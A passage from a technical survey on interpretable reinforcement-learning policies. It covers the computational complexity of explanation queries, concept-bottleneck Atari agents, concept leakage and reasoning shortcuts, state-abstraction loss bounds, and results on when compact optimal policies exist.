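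Linear models show the opposite pattern, and judging a policy by its list of weights can be misleading. Suppose a car brakes when 10a + 10b + c is at least 15, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Without c, the total can only be 0, 10 or 20, so adding 1 never changes whether the car brakes. The feature c is therefore redundant, although its weight is not zero. Detecting this in general requires checking whether some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold, which is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem.

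Global sufficient reasons are also very strict. They must include a feature even if it matters in only one state out of a billion, so they may include nearly every feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version, which fixes some features, draws the others at random, and requires the decision to stay the same with probability at least δ. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

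Averaging matters because adding a true fact can make the explanation of a single decision worse. Suppose a robot goes through a doorway unless the door is closed and the robot has no key. Right now the door is closed, the robot has a key, and it goes through. If all four combinations are equally likely, a random one leads to the same action 75% of the time. Fixing the fact that the door is closed lowers this to 50%. Averaged over the four situations, however, fixing the state of the door raises the probability of a match from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the global average. This is why removing features one at a time reliably ends in a minimal global reason, whereas finding a minimal local one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

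If the inputs come from a finite dataset, the global method runs in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. An engineer could apply it to a log of the states an agent has visited. The answer would hold only for those states, and a retrained agent may visit others. Still, a tree has no advantage over a network in complexity class for this question.

### Combining simple parts

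Some policies consist of several readable models that vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a sufficient reason, which is in P for one tree or one linear model, is coNP-complete for an ensemble of either, even if every member is very small. Two linear models are enough to make both this query and the minimum-change query intractable.

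Questions about an ensemble of trees are easier to answer when it has few trees. For a fixed number of trees, checking a reason, finding the minimum change and counting completions all take polynomial time, because a program can go through the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but ten have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones, though a person who has to read the trees might well prefer many shallow ones.

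Generalized additive models give each feature its own curve and add up the results, and people often choose them for their readability. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that the difficulty of answering queries about these models depends on what values the features can take. If each feature has only a few possible values, checking a reason, finding the smallest reason and finding the minimum change are all in P, since a program can tabulate every curve. With continuous features, such as a robot's joint angles, these queries stay in P for smooth piecewise-polynomial curves but become intractable if a neural network or a boosted ensemble of trees computes each curve, even though the plots can look similar.

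Another option is to keep the network and look for a circuit inside it, a small set of neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a circuit of limited size is NP-complete for one input. The global version, in which the circuit must work for all inputs, is harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). Finding a circuit remains hard when the network is shallow, and even approximating the smallest circuit is hard.

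Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier target, a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. The other neurons may be superfluous. They suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time, succeeds because it finds circuits of this kind. That could also explain why some circuits match the network on test inputs but fail on others.

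### Which features guarantee the goal?

None of these queries involves what happens after the action. One that does, for the bottom-left cell of the grid discussed earlier, is which features guarantee that the agent is in the goal within one step.

| Cell | x, y | Action | In the goal within one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5, 1.5 | right | no |
| Top right | 1.5, 1.5 | down | yes |
| Bottom left | 0.5, 0.5 | right | yes |
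| Bottom right (goal) | 1.5, 0.5 | down | yes |

If x is fixed at 0.5, the agent could still be in the top-left cell, from which it needs two steps. If y is fixed at 0.5, the agent must be in the bottom row, where it always succeeds. So x is the reason for the action, but the reason for the outcome is y, which nobody could identify by studying the policy alone.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, took a first step towards such questions. Their explanation covers a run of k steps and lists some features at each step. Fixing those features must force the network to choose the same k actions in every run that the environment's transitions allow:

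$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(s'_i, \pi(s'_i), s'_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{j \in E_i} s'_{i,j} = s_{i,j}\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \pi(s'_i) = a_i$$

Here T holds for the possible transitions, $E_i$ is the set of features fixed at step i, and $a_i$ is the action the agent took.

In the grid, an agent that starts from the top left goes right and then down. Fixing x at the first step is enough to explain both actions, because going right always puts the agent in the right-hand column. Explaining each step separately would list x twice. In a larger grid world with eight features per state, the smallest explanations averaged seven feature values when the method used the transitions and 35 when it combined separate explanations of each step. Five of the 64 feature values were enough to explain one run of eight steps.

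In the worst case, the computation the method requires grows exponentially with k. The method explains why the agent took a sequence of actions, but it does not show whether those actions lead to the goal.

### A complexity table for policies

A table for outcomes would need to specify the form of the environment as well as the class of policy. Several entries follow from the single-decision results if transitions are deterministic, the policy runs in polynomial time and k is small enough to simulate:

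| Query about reaching the goal within k steps | Every state listed | Policy and transitions are small trees, k fixed | Compact program gives the transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set that guarantees it | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change to the start that prevents it | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many starting states succeed? | P | P | #P-complete |

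If the environment is given as a list of states, a program can run the policy from each one and mark the states from which it succeeds. This works equally well for a decision tree and a neural network. Finding the smallest guarantee of success is still hard, because the program has to pick the fewest features that distinguish the current state from every state from which the policy fails.

The middle column assumes that each action either sets a feature to a fixed value or leaves it alone, as moves in the grid do. One can then unroll k steps into a single tree. If the policy and the transitions have eight leaves each, this tree has up to 64 leaves after one step, 262,144 after three and about 10¹⁸ after ten.

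Most simulators belong in the last column, where every entry is the same as for multilayer networks in the first table, even if the policy always takes the same action. Given any network, one can build an environment in which the first step leads to the goal exactly when the network outputs "yes" for the starting state. Any question about reaching the goal is then a question about the network, so simplifying the policy does not help. A designer who wants to answer questions about outcomes with little computation therefore needs a simple model of the environment as well as a simple policy.

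Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, proved a similar result for single decisions. They restrict explanations to realistic inputs, using a second model to identify them. If that model is a neural network, queries about a decision tree become as hard as queries about a network. The minimum-change query, for example, goes from being in P to being NP-complete.

For a policy, it is natural to consider only the states that the agent can reach. If the agent always starts from the top left of the grid, it never enters the bottom-left cell, so being in the bottom row is now a sufficient reason for going down, which it was not when all four cells were considered. When a compact program describes the environment and the number of steps is unlimited, deciding whether the agent ever reaches a given state is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of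 memory. This makes it at least as hard as any problem in the tables above.

A full table would also have to account for chance. "Guarantees the goal" would become "reaches the goal with probability at least δ", and computing that probability can be #P-hard even from a single known starting state.

### Computing time and human effort

A computer's worst-case running time is a poor measure of how hard a policy is for a person to understand. A computer can answer most of these queries almost instantly for a tree with ten thousand leaves that nobody can follow. It can also check a network with ten yes-or-no inputs by trying all 1,024 cases, though the network may still make no sense to anyone. Complexity classes describe how running time grows across a whole class of models, so they do not determine how small a tree must be for a person to understand it.

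Barceló and colleagues do not present their notion as definitive, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of queries and that worst cases may not reflect practice. In the grid-world experiments, the best method found a smallest explanation for 99.7% of the runs within its time limit, which supports the last point, although those agents were small.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is appropriate while researchers know so little about the structure of trained networks, and that experiments so far do not suggest real networks are much easier than the worst case. The hardness results are also useful without any theory of human understanding. If a query is NP-hard and P differs from NP, no fast method can answer it correctly in every case, so a vendor cannot guarantee quick, exact and minimal explanations for arbitrary networks.

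A result that a query is in P supports the weaker conclusion that a program can answer it correctly in reasonable time, so the user need not work out the answer by hand. But the answer is useful only to someone who knows what the features mean.

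## Giving the policy inputs that mean what their names say

A decision tree that plays Pong from the 210 by 160 pixels of an Atari screen might begin by testing whether the pixel in row 112, column 74 is brighter than 140. A reader could follow every test without learning whether the agent is reacting to the ball, a paddle or the score. The designer first has to turn the pixels into concepts, such as "height of the ball".

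### From pixels to concepts to actions

A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two functions. The function g turns the observation into a list of concepts, and f chooses the action from that list alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

People can read f, which may be a small tree, but they usually cannot read g, which may be a large neural network, so they have to trust the names on g's outputs.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from the ball to a paddle, and a decision tree picks the action. The researchers trained a small neural network on the relations for 20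 million frames, then distilled it into the tree. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, also combine concepts with distillation.

The trees scored at least as well as ordinary deep agents on all nine games, and slightly better on five. But the comparison is not entirely fair to the deep agents, because the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and added their own rewards in some games. In Skiing, for example, they rewarded progress towards the flags, and only the agents given this reward reached human scores.

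The relations matter because a decision tree cannot subtract one input from another. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at any of 100 heights. With the relation "ball is below paddle", a tree needs two leaves to choose which way to move. If it can only compare each height with a fixed number, it needs at least 199 leaves to make the same choice exactly. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six games and the neural networks on only one, since a network can compute the relations itself.

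Their most striking result came from Pong, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. The tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then noticed that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which probably makes the paddle easier to follow.

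To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both their agent and the deep agents then did no better than random play. Importance maps for the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so nobody looking at them would have suspected a problem. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their own agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects, and it could then play with or without a visible opponent.

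Reading the tree exposed the fault because the input named "opponent's paddle" did refer to the opponent's paddle. The agents got their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the game's memory, and a robot with a camera has no equivalent. The researchers also tested noisier inputs, with 5% of objects missing and random position errors of about three pixels. Versions with a neural network in place of the tree still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo. But random errors are easier to tolerate than a detector that consistently mistakes one object for another. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the memory reader with object detectors that learn without labels, so the meaning of each concept needs to be checked.

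### When a concept carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when a learned concept contains information that its name does not suggest. Take the four-cell grid again, and put a wall between the bottom-left cell and the goal. From the bottom left, the agent now has to go up, then right, then down. Suppose the designer supplies one concept, "left column", and trains the network and the tree together. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training could produce this:

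| Cell | "Left column" score | Rounded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | yes | right |
| Bottom left | 0.7 | yes | up |
| Top right | 0.1 | no | down |
| Bottom right (goal) | 0.1 | no | down |

The concept is correct in every cell after rounding, and the policy is optimal. But the tree has to test whether the score is above 0.8. A reader would think the agent goes right when it is quite sure it is in the left column, although the test actually detects the row.

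Information theory gives a way to measure the leak. Let C be the true value of the concept, Ĉ the network's score, and Z some other feature, such as the row. The concept leaks information about Z if

$$I(\hat{C}; Z \mid C) > 0$$

The left-hand side is how many bits someone who already knows C learns about Z from the score. If the four cells are equally likely, the leak here is half a bit, because the score reveals the row in the left column and nothing about it in the right. The shared-concept symmetry described earlier would not detect this leak, since moving between rows does not change how well "left column" applies.

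The score defines a different concept at each cut-off. The cells that score above 0.5 are the left column, so the name "left column" fits. Only the top-left cell scores above 0.8, so calling that set "left column" is not a sound translation in the sense of Barbiero and colleagues.

The designer can stop this leak by rounding the score before it reaches the tree. The agent then fails the task, but the failure shows that the vocabulary has no concept for the row. Rounding does not stop every leak. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a network could use impossible ones, such as a ball both left and right of the paddle, to encode information that the concepts' names don't describe.

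Designers are most tempted to let unnamed information leak past the bottleneck when the vocabulary is too small for the task. For example, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their object lists do not describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Some other designers add a channel for such information, but Delfosse and colleagues left it out so that people could understand the agent.

### When the wrong concepts earn the same reward

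A concept can also mean something different from its name without lowering the agent's reward. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in classifiers that extract concepts with a neural network and then apply known logical rules. They call it a reasoning shortcut when the model does as well as possible on its training objective with concepts that do not match the true ones.

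Their example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. More data will not help, because the network makes no mistakes even on a training set with every possible case. But the explanation is wrong whenever there is a pedestrian, and the error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

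Marconato and colleagues show how to count these shortcuts. Let α map each true combination of concepts to the combination that the network reports. If the rule π is fixed, the network fits the data perfectly whenever

$$\pi(\alpha(c)) = \pi(c) \quad \text{for every combination } c \text{ in the data}$$

If M combinations lead to the same action, the network can output any of the M for each of them, which gives $M^M$ possibilities. In the original grid without the wall, with "left column" and "top row" as the two concepts, the tree sends the agent right from two cells and down from two, so there are $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. All 16 identify the column correctly because the tree tests it, but the output for "top row" can be true or false in any cell because the tree never uses it.

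Their theory assumes that every training example comes with the correct answer. Reward is more permissive, since the agent only has to pick an optimal action and there may be several. From the top-left cell of the grid, going right and going down both reach the goal in two moves, and in the goal itself either action keeps the agent there. The condition becomes

$$\pi(\alpha(c)) \in A^*(c)$$

where $A^*(c)$ is the set of optimal actions. The network can now report any of the four combinations in the top-left cell and in the goal, and either of two in the other cells. That makes $4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 64$ maps and 63 shortcuts, and some of them get the column wrong:

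| Cell | Really in left column? | Network's "left column" | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | no | down | 98.01 |
| Top right | no | no | down | 99 |
| Bottom left | yes | yes | right | 99 |
| Bottom right (goal) | no | yes | right | 100 |

In this network, the label "left column" actually refers to the bottom row. The tree's rule is still "if in the left column, go right, otherwise go down", and the agent still earns the most reward possible from every cell, so checking the tree and the score would not reveal the error.

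The same could happen in Pong. If the agent learned its concepts from reward, a concept named "height of the ball" could come to track the opponent's paddle. The tree would then appear to follow the ball, and the fault that Delfosse and colleagues found by reading the tree would be hidden inside the network.

Reinforcement learning agents usually learn the rule along with the concepts, which allows more errors. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, calls these joint reasoning shortcuts. Some are harmless. If the network swaps "left" and "right" and the tree swaps its two branches, someone only has to rename the concepts. In other cases, errors in the concepts and the rule cancel out during training but not afterwards. The introduction describes a model that learns whether the sum of two digits is odd, from data with no pairs of an even digit followed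 by an odd one. The model answers correctly on the training pairs but fails on even-odd pairs.

### Ways to rule out shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training data. This is expensive, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels, because a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and get the others wrong. When the model also learns the rule it applies to the concepts, that rule can be wrong even if the concepts are accurate.

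Adding a second task can also remove shortcuts. A model that has to predict both the sum and the product of two handwritten digits has fewer ways to confuse the digits than one that predicts only the sum. In the grid, the designer could require the network's concepts to give each cell's correct value, through a fixed table, as well as an optimal action. Only the top-left cell has the value 98.01 and only the goal has the value 100, so their values identify them. The other two cells share the value 99 but need different actions, which tells them apart. This removes all 63 shortcuts, but the designer has to know the values beforehand.

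Designers can also rule out shortcuts by restricting the network. If the task is to compute the exclusive-or of two bits, a network that reads both bits together allows 15 shortcuts. Applying one small network to each bit separately leaves only one, which is to flip both bits. Object-centred agents get some of this benefit by describing each object separately.

None of these remedies works everywhere. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* compares ten of them, including concept labels. Researchers had tested four of the ten on a dataset of real driving scenes, and none of the four prevented every shortcut. The models also tend to assign high confidence to wrong concepts, so a designer cannot rely on that confidence. A better check is to train several models and compare their concepts on the same inputs. Any disagreement means that at least one model has the wrong concepts, but the models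 can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

### What it takes to recover the true concepts

Learning concepts from the screens alone does not avoid the problem. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that nobody can recover the factors behind a set of observations without labels or some further assumption. A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, h and v, both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Then the mixtures

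$$a = \frac{h+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{h-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network that uses a and b can reproduce every screen just as well as one that uses h and v, so no amount of data favours the intended pair.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents a theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues that gives conditions under which a model with the best possible fit must have the true concepts:

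- The correct answer depends on the input only through the true concepts.
- Each input determines its true concepts.
- The rule gives one answer for each combination of concepts.
- If the model is torn between two combinations with different answers, it is less confident than it would be about the clearer of the two.
- No deterministic shortcut exists, meaning that α has to report every combination correctly.

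*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that a similar guarantee holds for models that learn their rule, provided they have no deterministic joint shortcuts.

Several of these conditions are hard to meet in reinforcement learning. When the ball flickers out of a Pong frame, its position cannot be determined from that frame alone. States with several optimal actions have no single correct answer. The last condition is the hardest because, without restrictions on the network, a shortcut exists whenever two combinations of concepts share an action. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations and an Atari console has 18 actions, so if all the combinations occur, the choice of action alone cannot identify the concepts.

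Another way to recover the factors is to intervene on them. Joshi and colleagues explain that this typically requires observations under several interventions and usually leaves the factors' order and scale undetermined. If two factors always change together, no method can separate them.

An agent's own actions can serve as interventions on whatever they affect. In the grid, moving right from the top-left cell changes the column but not the row. The faulty "left column" concept is off both before and after this move, so one trial reveals the fault to anyone who knows what "right" does. In Pong, the agent can learn which part of the screen is its own paddle by moving it. But it directly controls neither the ball nor the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball almost perfectly in normal play, so Delfosse and colleagues had to change the game, by hiding the opponent or by making it stop after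 each return.

The agent's actions are also poor experiments if it chooses them in response to what it sees. A trained Pong agent moves up when the opponent's paddle is higher, so changes that follow the move may be due to the move or to the opponent's position. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem, as does resetting a simulator to the same state and trying each action in turn.

### What compressing the states can cost

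Correct concepts can still hurt performance if they give the same description to states that call for different treatment. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, put a limit on the damage. They merge states into groups and build a smaller task in which each group has the weighted average of its members' rewards and transitions. Suppose that, for every action, the optimal Q-values of any two states in a group differ by at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the best policy for the smaller task loses at most

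$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof first bounds the error from averaging within a group by ε. This error accumulates over future steps to at most ε/(1 − γ) in each Q-value. The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, which gives the bound its second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

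No policy can lose more than the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2.

| γ | Maximum value | Bound on the loss | Uninformative from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | ε = 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | ε = 0.005 |

At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of 100 requires the Q-values in each group to agree to within 0.0005. Concepts that leave out only irrelevant details can meet this requirement, because ε is then exactly zero. Abel and colleagues test a grid ten cells high and four wide, where the reward is at the top and the column makes no difference. Merging the cells in each row reduces 40 states to 10 without any loss. For concepts that are only approximately right, the bound is nearly always useless at this discount.

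The actual loss can also be severe, as in the four-cell grid. Merging the cells by column makes the top-right cell and the goal one state. Going left is worth about 97 in the top-right cell and 100 in the goal, where the agent stays whatever it does, so ε is about 3 and the bound is about 60,000. In the smaller task, with equal weights, the merged state earns an average of 0.5 per step whether the agent goes down or right, so both actions appear to be worth 50. If the planner chooses right, an agent in the top-right cell stays there forever and earns nothing instead of 99.

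Yet the one-test tree, which uses only the column, is optimal. A set of concepts can therefore be enough to express a good policy even when planning with those concepts alone can't find it. A method that tried both policies in the real grid would detect the difference immediately.

Abel and colleagues found in experiments at γ = 0.95 that merging states lost less value than the bound allows. In a taxi task with 626 states, merging with ε between 0.02 and 0.025 lost no value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of 20. Merging more states caused a sudden drop in value. They attribute this to the task having a goal, since an agent that loses a crucial piece of information may never reach the goal and so receive no reward.

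The bound is also hard to use before solving the task, because ε depends on the optimal Q-values. Abel and colleagues solved each task to compute these values before merging any states. They also give a bound that requires only that merged states have similar rewards and transitions, but it grows with the number of states and has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator. At γ = 0.99, it is about 8 million times ε even for a task with four states.

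## Checking that a good interpretable policy exists

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) splits the question of whether a good interpretable policy exists into expressivity and succinctness. An expressivity result shows that a class of policies contains an optimal or near-optimal policy for every task of a given kind. A succinctness result bounds how large that policy has to be.

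Expressivity alone is often easy to get. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal memoryless policy that picks one action per state, and a large enough decision tree can represent that policy by giving each state its own leaf. But such a tree is no more readable than a table with a row for every state, so interpretability depends on the tree's size.

### Policies written as loops

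Shabadi and colleagues study maps that divide a square into convex polygonal regions. Each region allows movement in some of the directions left, right, up and down, and in any mixture of those directions. A move is a straight line of any length within one region. The agent starts at a fixed point and has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

The simplest readable policy gives each region one direction. Such a policy works on a map called the spiral, where four regions surround a small triangular target. The agent goes right in the bottom region, up in the right-hand one, left in the top one and down in the left-hand one. From (0, 0) it moves to (26, 0), then (26, 26), (2, 26) and (2, 2), so each lap brings it two units further in. It reaches the target on its 25th move.

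On another map, the shortest path crosses a triangular region twice, going right the first time and left the second. A policy that assigns one direction to each region cannot produce this path. The agent's exact position would be enough to choose the direction, because a shortest path never visits the same point twice. One bit of memory, recording whether the agent has already crossed the region, would also be enough.

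The language Shabadi and colleagues propose is inspired by a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. The mouse explored a maze and then remembered only the points where it had to turn. A program is a sequence of loops. In each loop, the agent follows a set of rules until it reaches a subgoal, which is an edge of some region. Each rule applies to one segment of an edge and lists other segments to aim for, in order of priority. It also specifies which end of the target segment the agent should aim closest to.

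In the spiral, for example, the rule for the bottom-left diagonal amounts to "go to the target's edge if one move can reach it, and otherwise go to the bottom-right diagonal, as close to the centre as possible". The whole program is one loop with four rules, and it would still have four if the agent needed a thousand laps instead of six.

### Counting the lines of the program

To construct such a program, the algorithm first builds a tree of shortest paths backwards from the target. It starts with the target's edges and adds every point on the neighbouring regions' edges from which one move reaches the target. It then adds the points one move further away, and so on, discarding any point it has already covered, so each point enters the tree at the smallest possible number of moves from the target. The tree can grow forever, but a 1995 result by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli limits how much of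 it the algorithm must build to include a given starting point.

The algorithm then compresses the path from the start. Whenever the path meets an edge for the first time, the algorithm begins a new loop. When the path repeats a crossing between two edges, the algorithm merges the two target segments.

The bound on the program's size comes from counting edges. With R regions there are at most R² edges, and so at most R² loops. A path that circles without crossing itself can stop circling only by reaching an edge it has never visited, which starts a new loop. Each loop of the program therefore contains at most one circuit, and Shabadi and colleagues show that an edge needs at most twelve targets, six for each region it borders. The path has met only m edges by the m-th loop, so that loop has at most 12m targets. The total is

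$$\sum_{m=1}^{R^2} 12m = 6R^2(R^2+1),$$

which is of order R⁴. For five regions this allows 3,900 targets, while the program for the spiral has five.

The bound is loose partly because it overestimates the number of edges. Two convex regions share at most one edge, so by Euler's formula for planar maps there are at most 3R + 6 edges, including the outer border. Substituting this into the same sum gives a bound of order R². With 100 regions, the bound falls from about 600 million targets to about 560,000, which is still far more than anyone could read.

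The bound also assumes that each segment takes a fixed amount of space to write down, but the endpoints are fractions that may need more digits as the path gets longer. The program for a thousand-lap spiral would have only four rules, but the numbers in them could be very long.

The theorem applies only under narrow conditions. The designer must know the map, the outcome of every move must be certain, and the program works from only one starting point. The proof also works only in two dimensions, because it relies on a closed loop separating an inside from an outside. In three dimensions, no algorithm can even decide for every map whether the target is reachable. The theorem concerns the exact minimum number of moves, and Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether much smaller programs could do nearly as well.

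These programs are shorter partly because the agent keeps track of which loop it is in, which is a form of memory. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses memory in a similar way for agents that see only part of the state. Such agents may need unlimited memory to act optimally, so even expressivity can fail for them. Given a finite-memory policy, the method rewrites it exactly as a small machine with a few memory states, in which decision trees choose the actions and the switches between memory states.

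The result is easier to read, but people sometimes still have to interpret it. In one case, the rules sent the agent south, then east, north and west, and a person had to work out that it was going in circles.

### Shallow trees for mazes

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove a similar result for decision trees. Their mazes have k axis-aligned box obstacles in d dimensions, and the agent takes unit steps towards a goal. Each test in the tree may compare a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. They prove that some tree with depth of order log k + 2^d is optimal from every starting point.

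The proof in two dimensions extends the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adds two lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into cells, each either fully open or fully blocked. Inside an open cell, the agent can take its horizontal and vertical steps in any order, so a shortest path can be rearranged to always leave a cell at a corner without adding any steps. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree locates the agent's cell by binary search and compares the routes through the cell's corners (at most four).

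With 100 obstacles, this takes about 19 tests per decision, 16 to find the cell and three to compare its corners. But there can be more than 40,000 cells, and the construction gives each its own part of the tree. A person can easily work out a single action but could not understand the whole policy. So the "no tradeoff" in the title holds if we measure interpretability by depth. If we measure it by the number of leaves, the theorem guarantees only a tree whose size grows roughly with the square of the number of obstacles.

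The cost also rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Mansour and colleagues suggest that drug dosing resembles a maze, with unsafe doses as obstacles. With ten drugs, a cell can have 1,024 corners to compare. (The construction also runs a separate binary search in each dimension, so its first term is really d log k, which makes no difference when d is fixed.)

The theorem covers one kind of randomness, in which every action fails with the same probability and leaves the agent where it was. This slows all routes equally, so the best route stays the same. The theorem does not cover a slippery floor that pushes the agent sideways, which could change the best route. Mansour and colleagues also give no matching lower bound, so much smaller trees may exist.

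### An error that shrinks with depth

Another approach is to accept some loss and bound it. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, do this for job-shop scheduling, where a factory has to order the operations on its machines so that all the jobs finish as early as possible. Their policies are nested if-else statements. The conditions are linear functions of five concepts, such as the share of machines that are free, and the actions are five standard rules, such as "do the shortest operation first". For the best program of depth d, their theorem gives

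$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{L_V + L_Q}{1-\gamma}\, c^{\,d}$$

Here $L_V$ and $L_Q$ limit how fast the optimal values V* and Q* can change between nearby states, and c is a number below 1.

The program divides the states into cells and takes one action throughout each cell. If that action is optimal for one state in the cell, it can't be much worse than optimal for the others, because their values are similar. The loss in one step is at most $(L_V + L_Q)$ times the width of the cell, and summing the discounted losses over time multiplies this bound by $1/(1 - \gamma)$.

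The exponential comes from assuming that every test splits a cell into two, each at most a fraction c of the old cell's size. The proof then assumes that a cell's width shrinks at the same rate, which does not follow. Suppose there are two concepts and every test halves the cell along the first one. After ten tests, each cell has 1/1,024 of the original area but still covers the full range of the second concept. If the best action depends only on the second concept, the tests do not help choose it.

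One can repair the theorem by halving the concepts in turn, but progress is then much slower:

| Depth | Leaves | Width of a cell in each of five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/4 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1/8 |

Better tests cannot improve much on this rate, because the $2^d$ cells must fill a five-dimensional space. Suppose γ is 0.99 and V* and Q* can each vary by 100 across that space. The bound then starts at 20,000, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 takes 55 levels and about 36 quadrillion leaves. Hu and colleagues limited their programs to depth four, which is too shallow to halve the range of all five concepts even once. Their programs beat a neural network that chose among the same rules, but the theorem does not explain why.

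The assumption that values change smoothly can also fail. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close together, but the walk to the goal may be much longer from one than from the other. The theorem treats the five concepts as the complete state. Its V* is the best result from switching between the five rules, and a schedule that follows none of them might do better.

### Simple environments without simple policies

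An environment with a short description may not have a short optimal policy, but it can help if the environment is factored, meaning that its state is a list of variables and each variable's next value depends on only a few others. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller, 2013) shows that if the value function is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, then under some restrictions the resulting policy is a compact decision list, which is a series of if-then rules checked in order. But this value function is usually an approximation, and it may be a poor one.

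A good interpretable policy is not guaranteed to exist in general. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proved that some factored environments have no compact policy that is even close to optimal. In these environments, each variable depends on a fixed number of others, and the reward is a linear function of the state.

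They measure a policy by the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes it. This covers trees, linear rules and neural networks, because each converts into a circuit that is not much larger. They assume that some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits, which complexity theorists widely believe. Under this assumption, the theorem gives a family of environments, one for each n, with descriptions of polynomial size. For any two polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal reward.

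The proof uses a conversation between a verifier, who has limited computing power and can toss coins, and a prover with unlimited power. If a statement is true, some prover can convince the verifier every time, and if it is false, every prover almost always fails. Every problem in PSPACE has such a conversation. Allender and colleagues turn the conversation into a task where the state is the verifier's memory, the actions are the prover's messages, and the agent earns a reward if it convinces the verifier.

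Suppose a small circuit could play the prover and earn 1% of the optimal reward. One could then decide whether a statement is true by running the circuit against the verifier a thousand times and checking whether it ever succeeded. This procedure would fit in a circuit of polynomial size, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem does not exclude short programs that run for a very long time, such as "try every possible conversation and send the message with the best chance of success". This program is optimal, but it is impossible to carry out by hand, like the one-line policy that compares a trillion sequences of moves.

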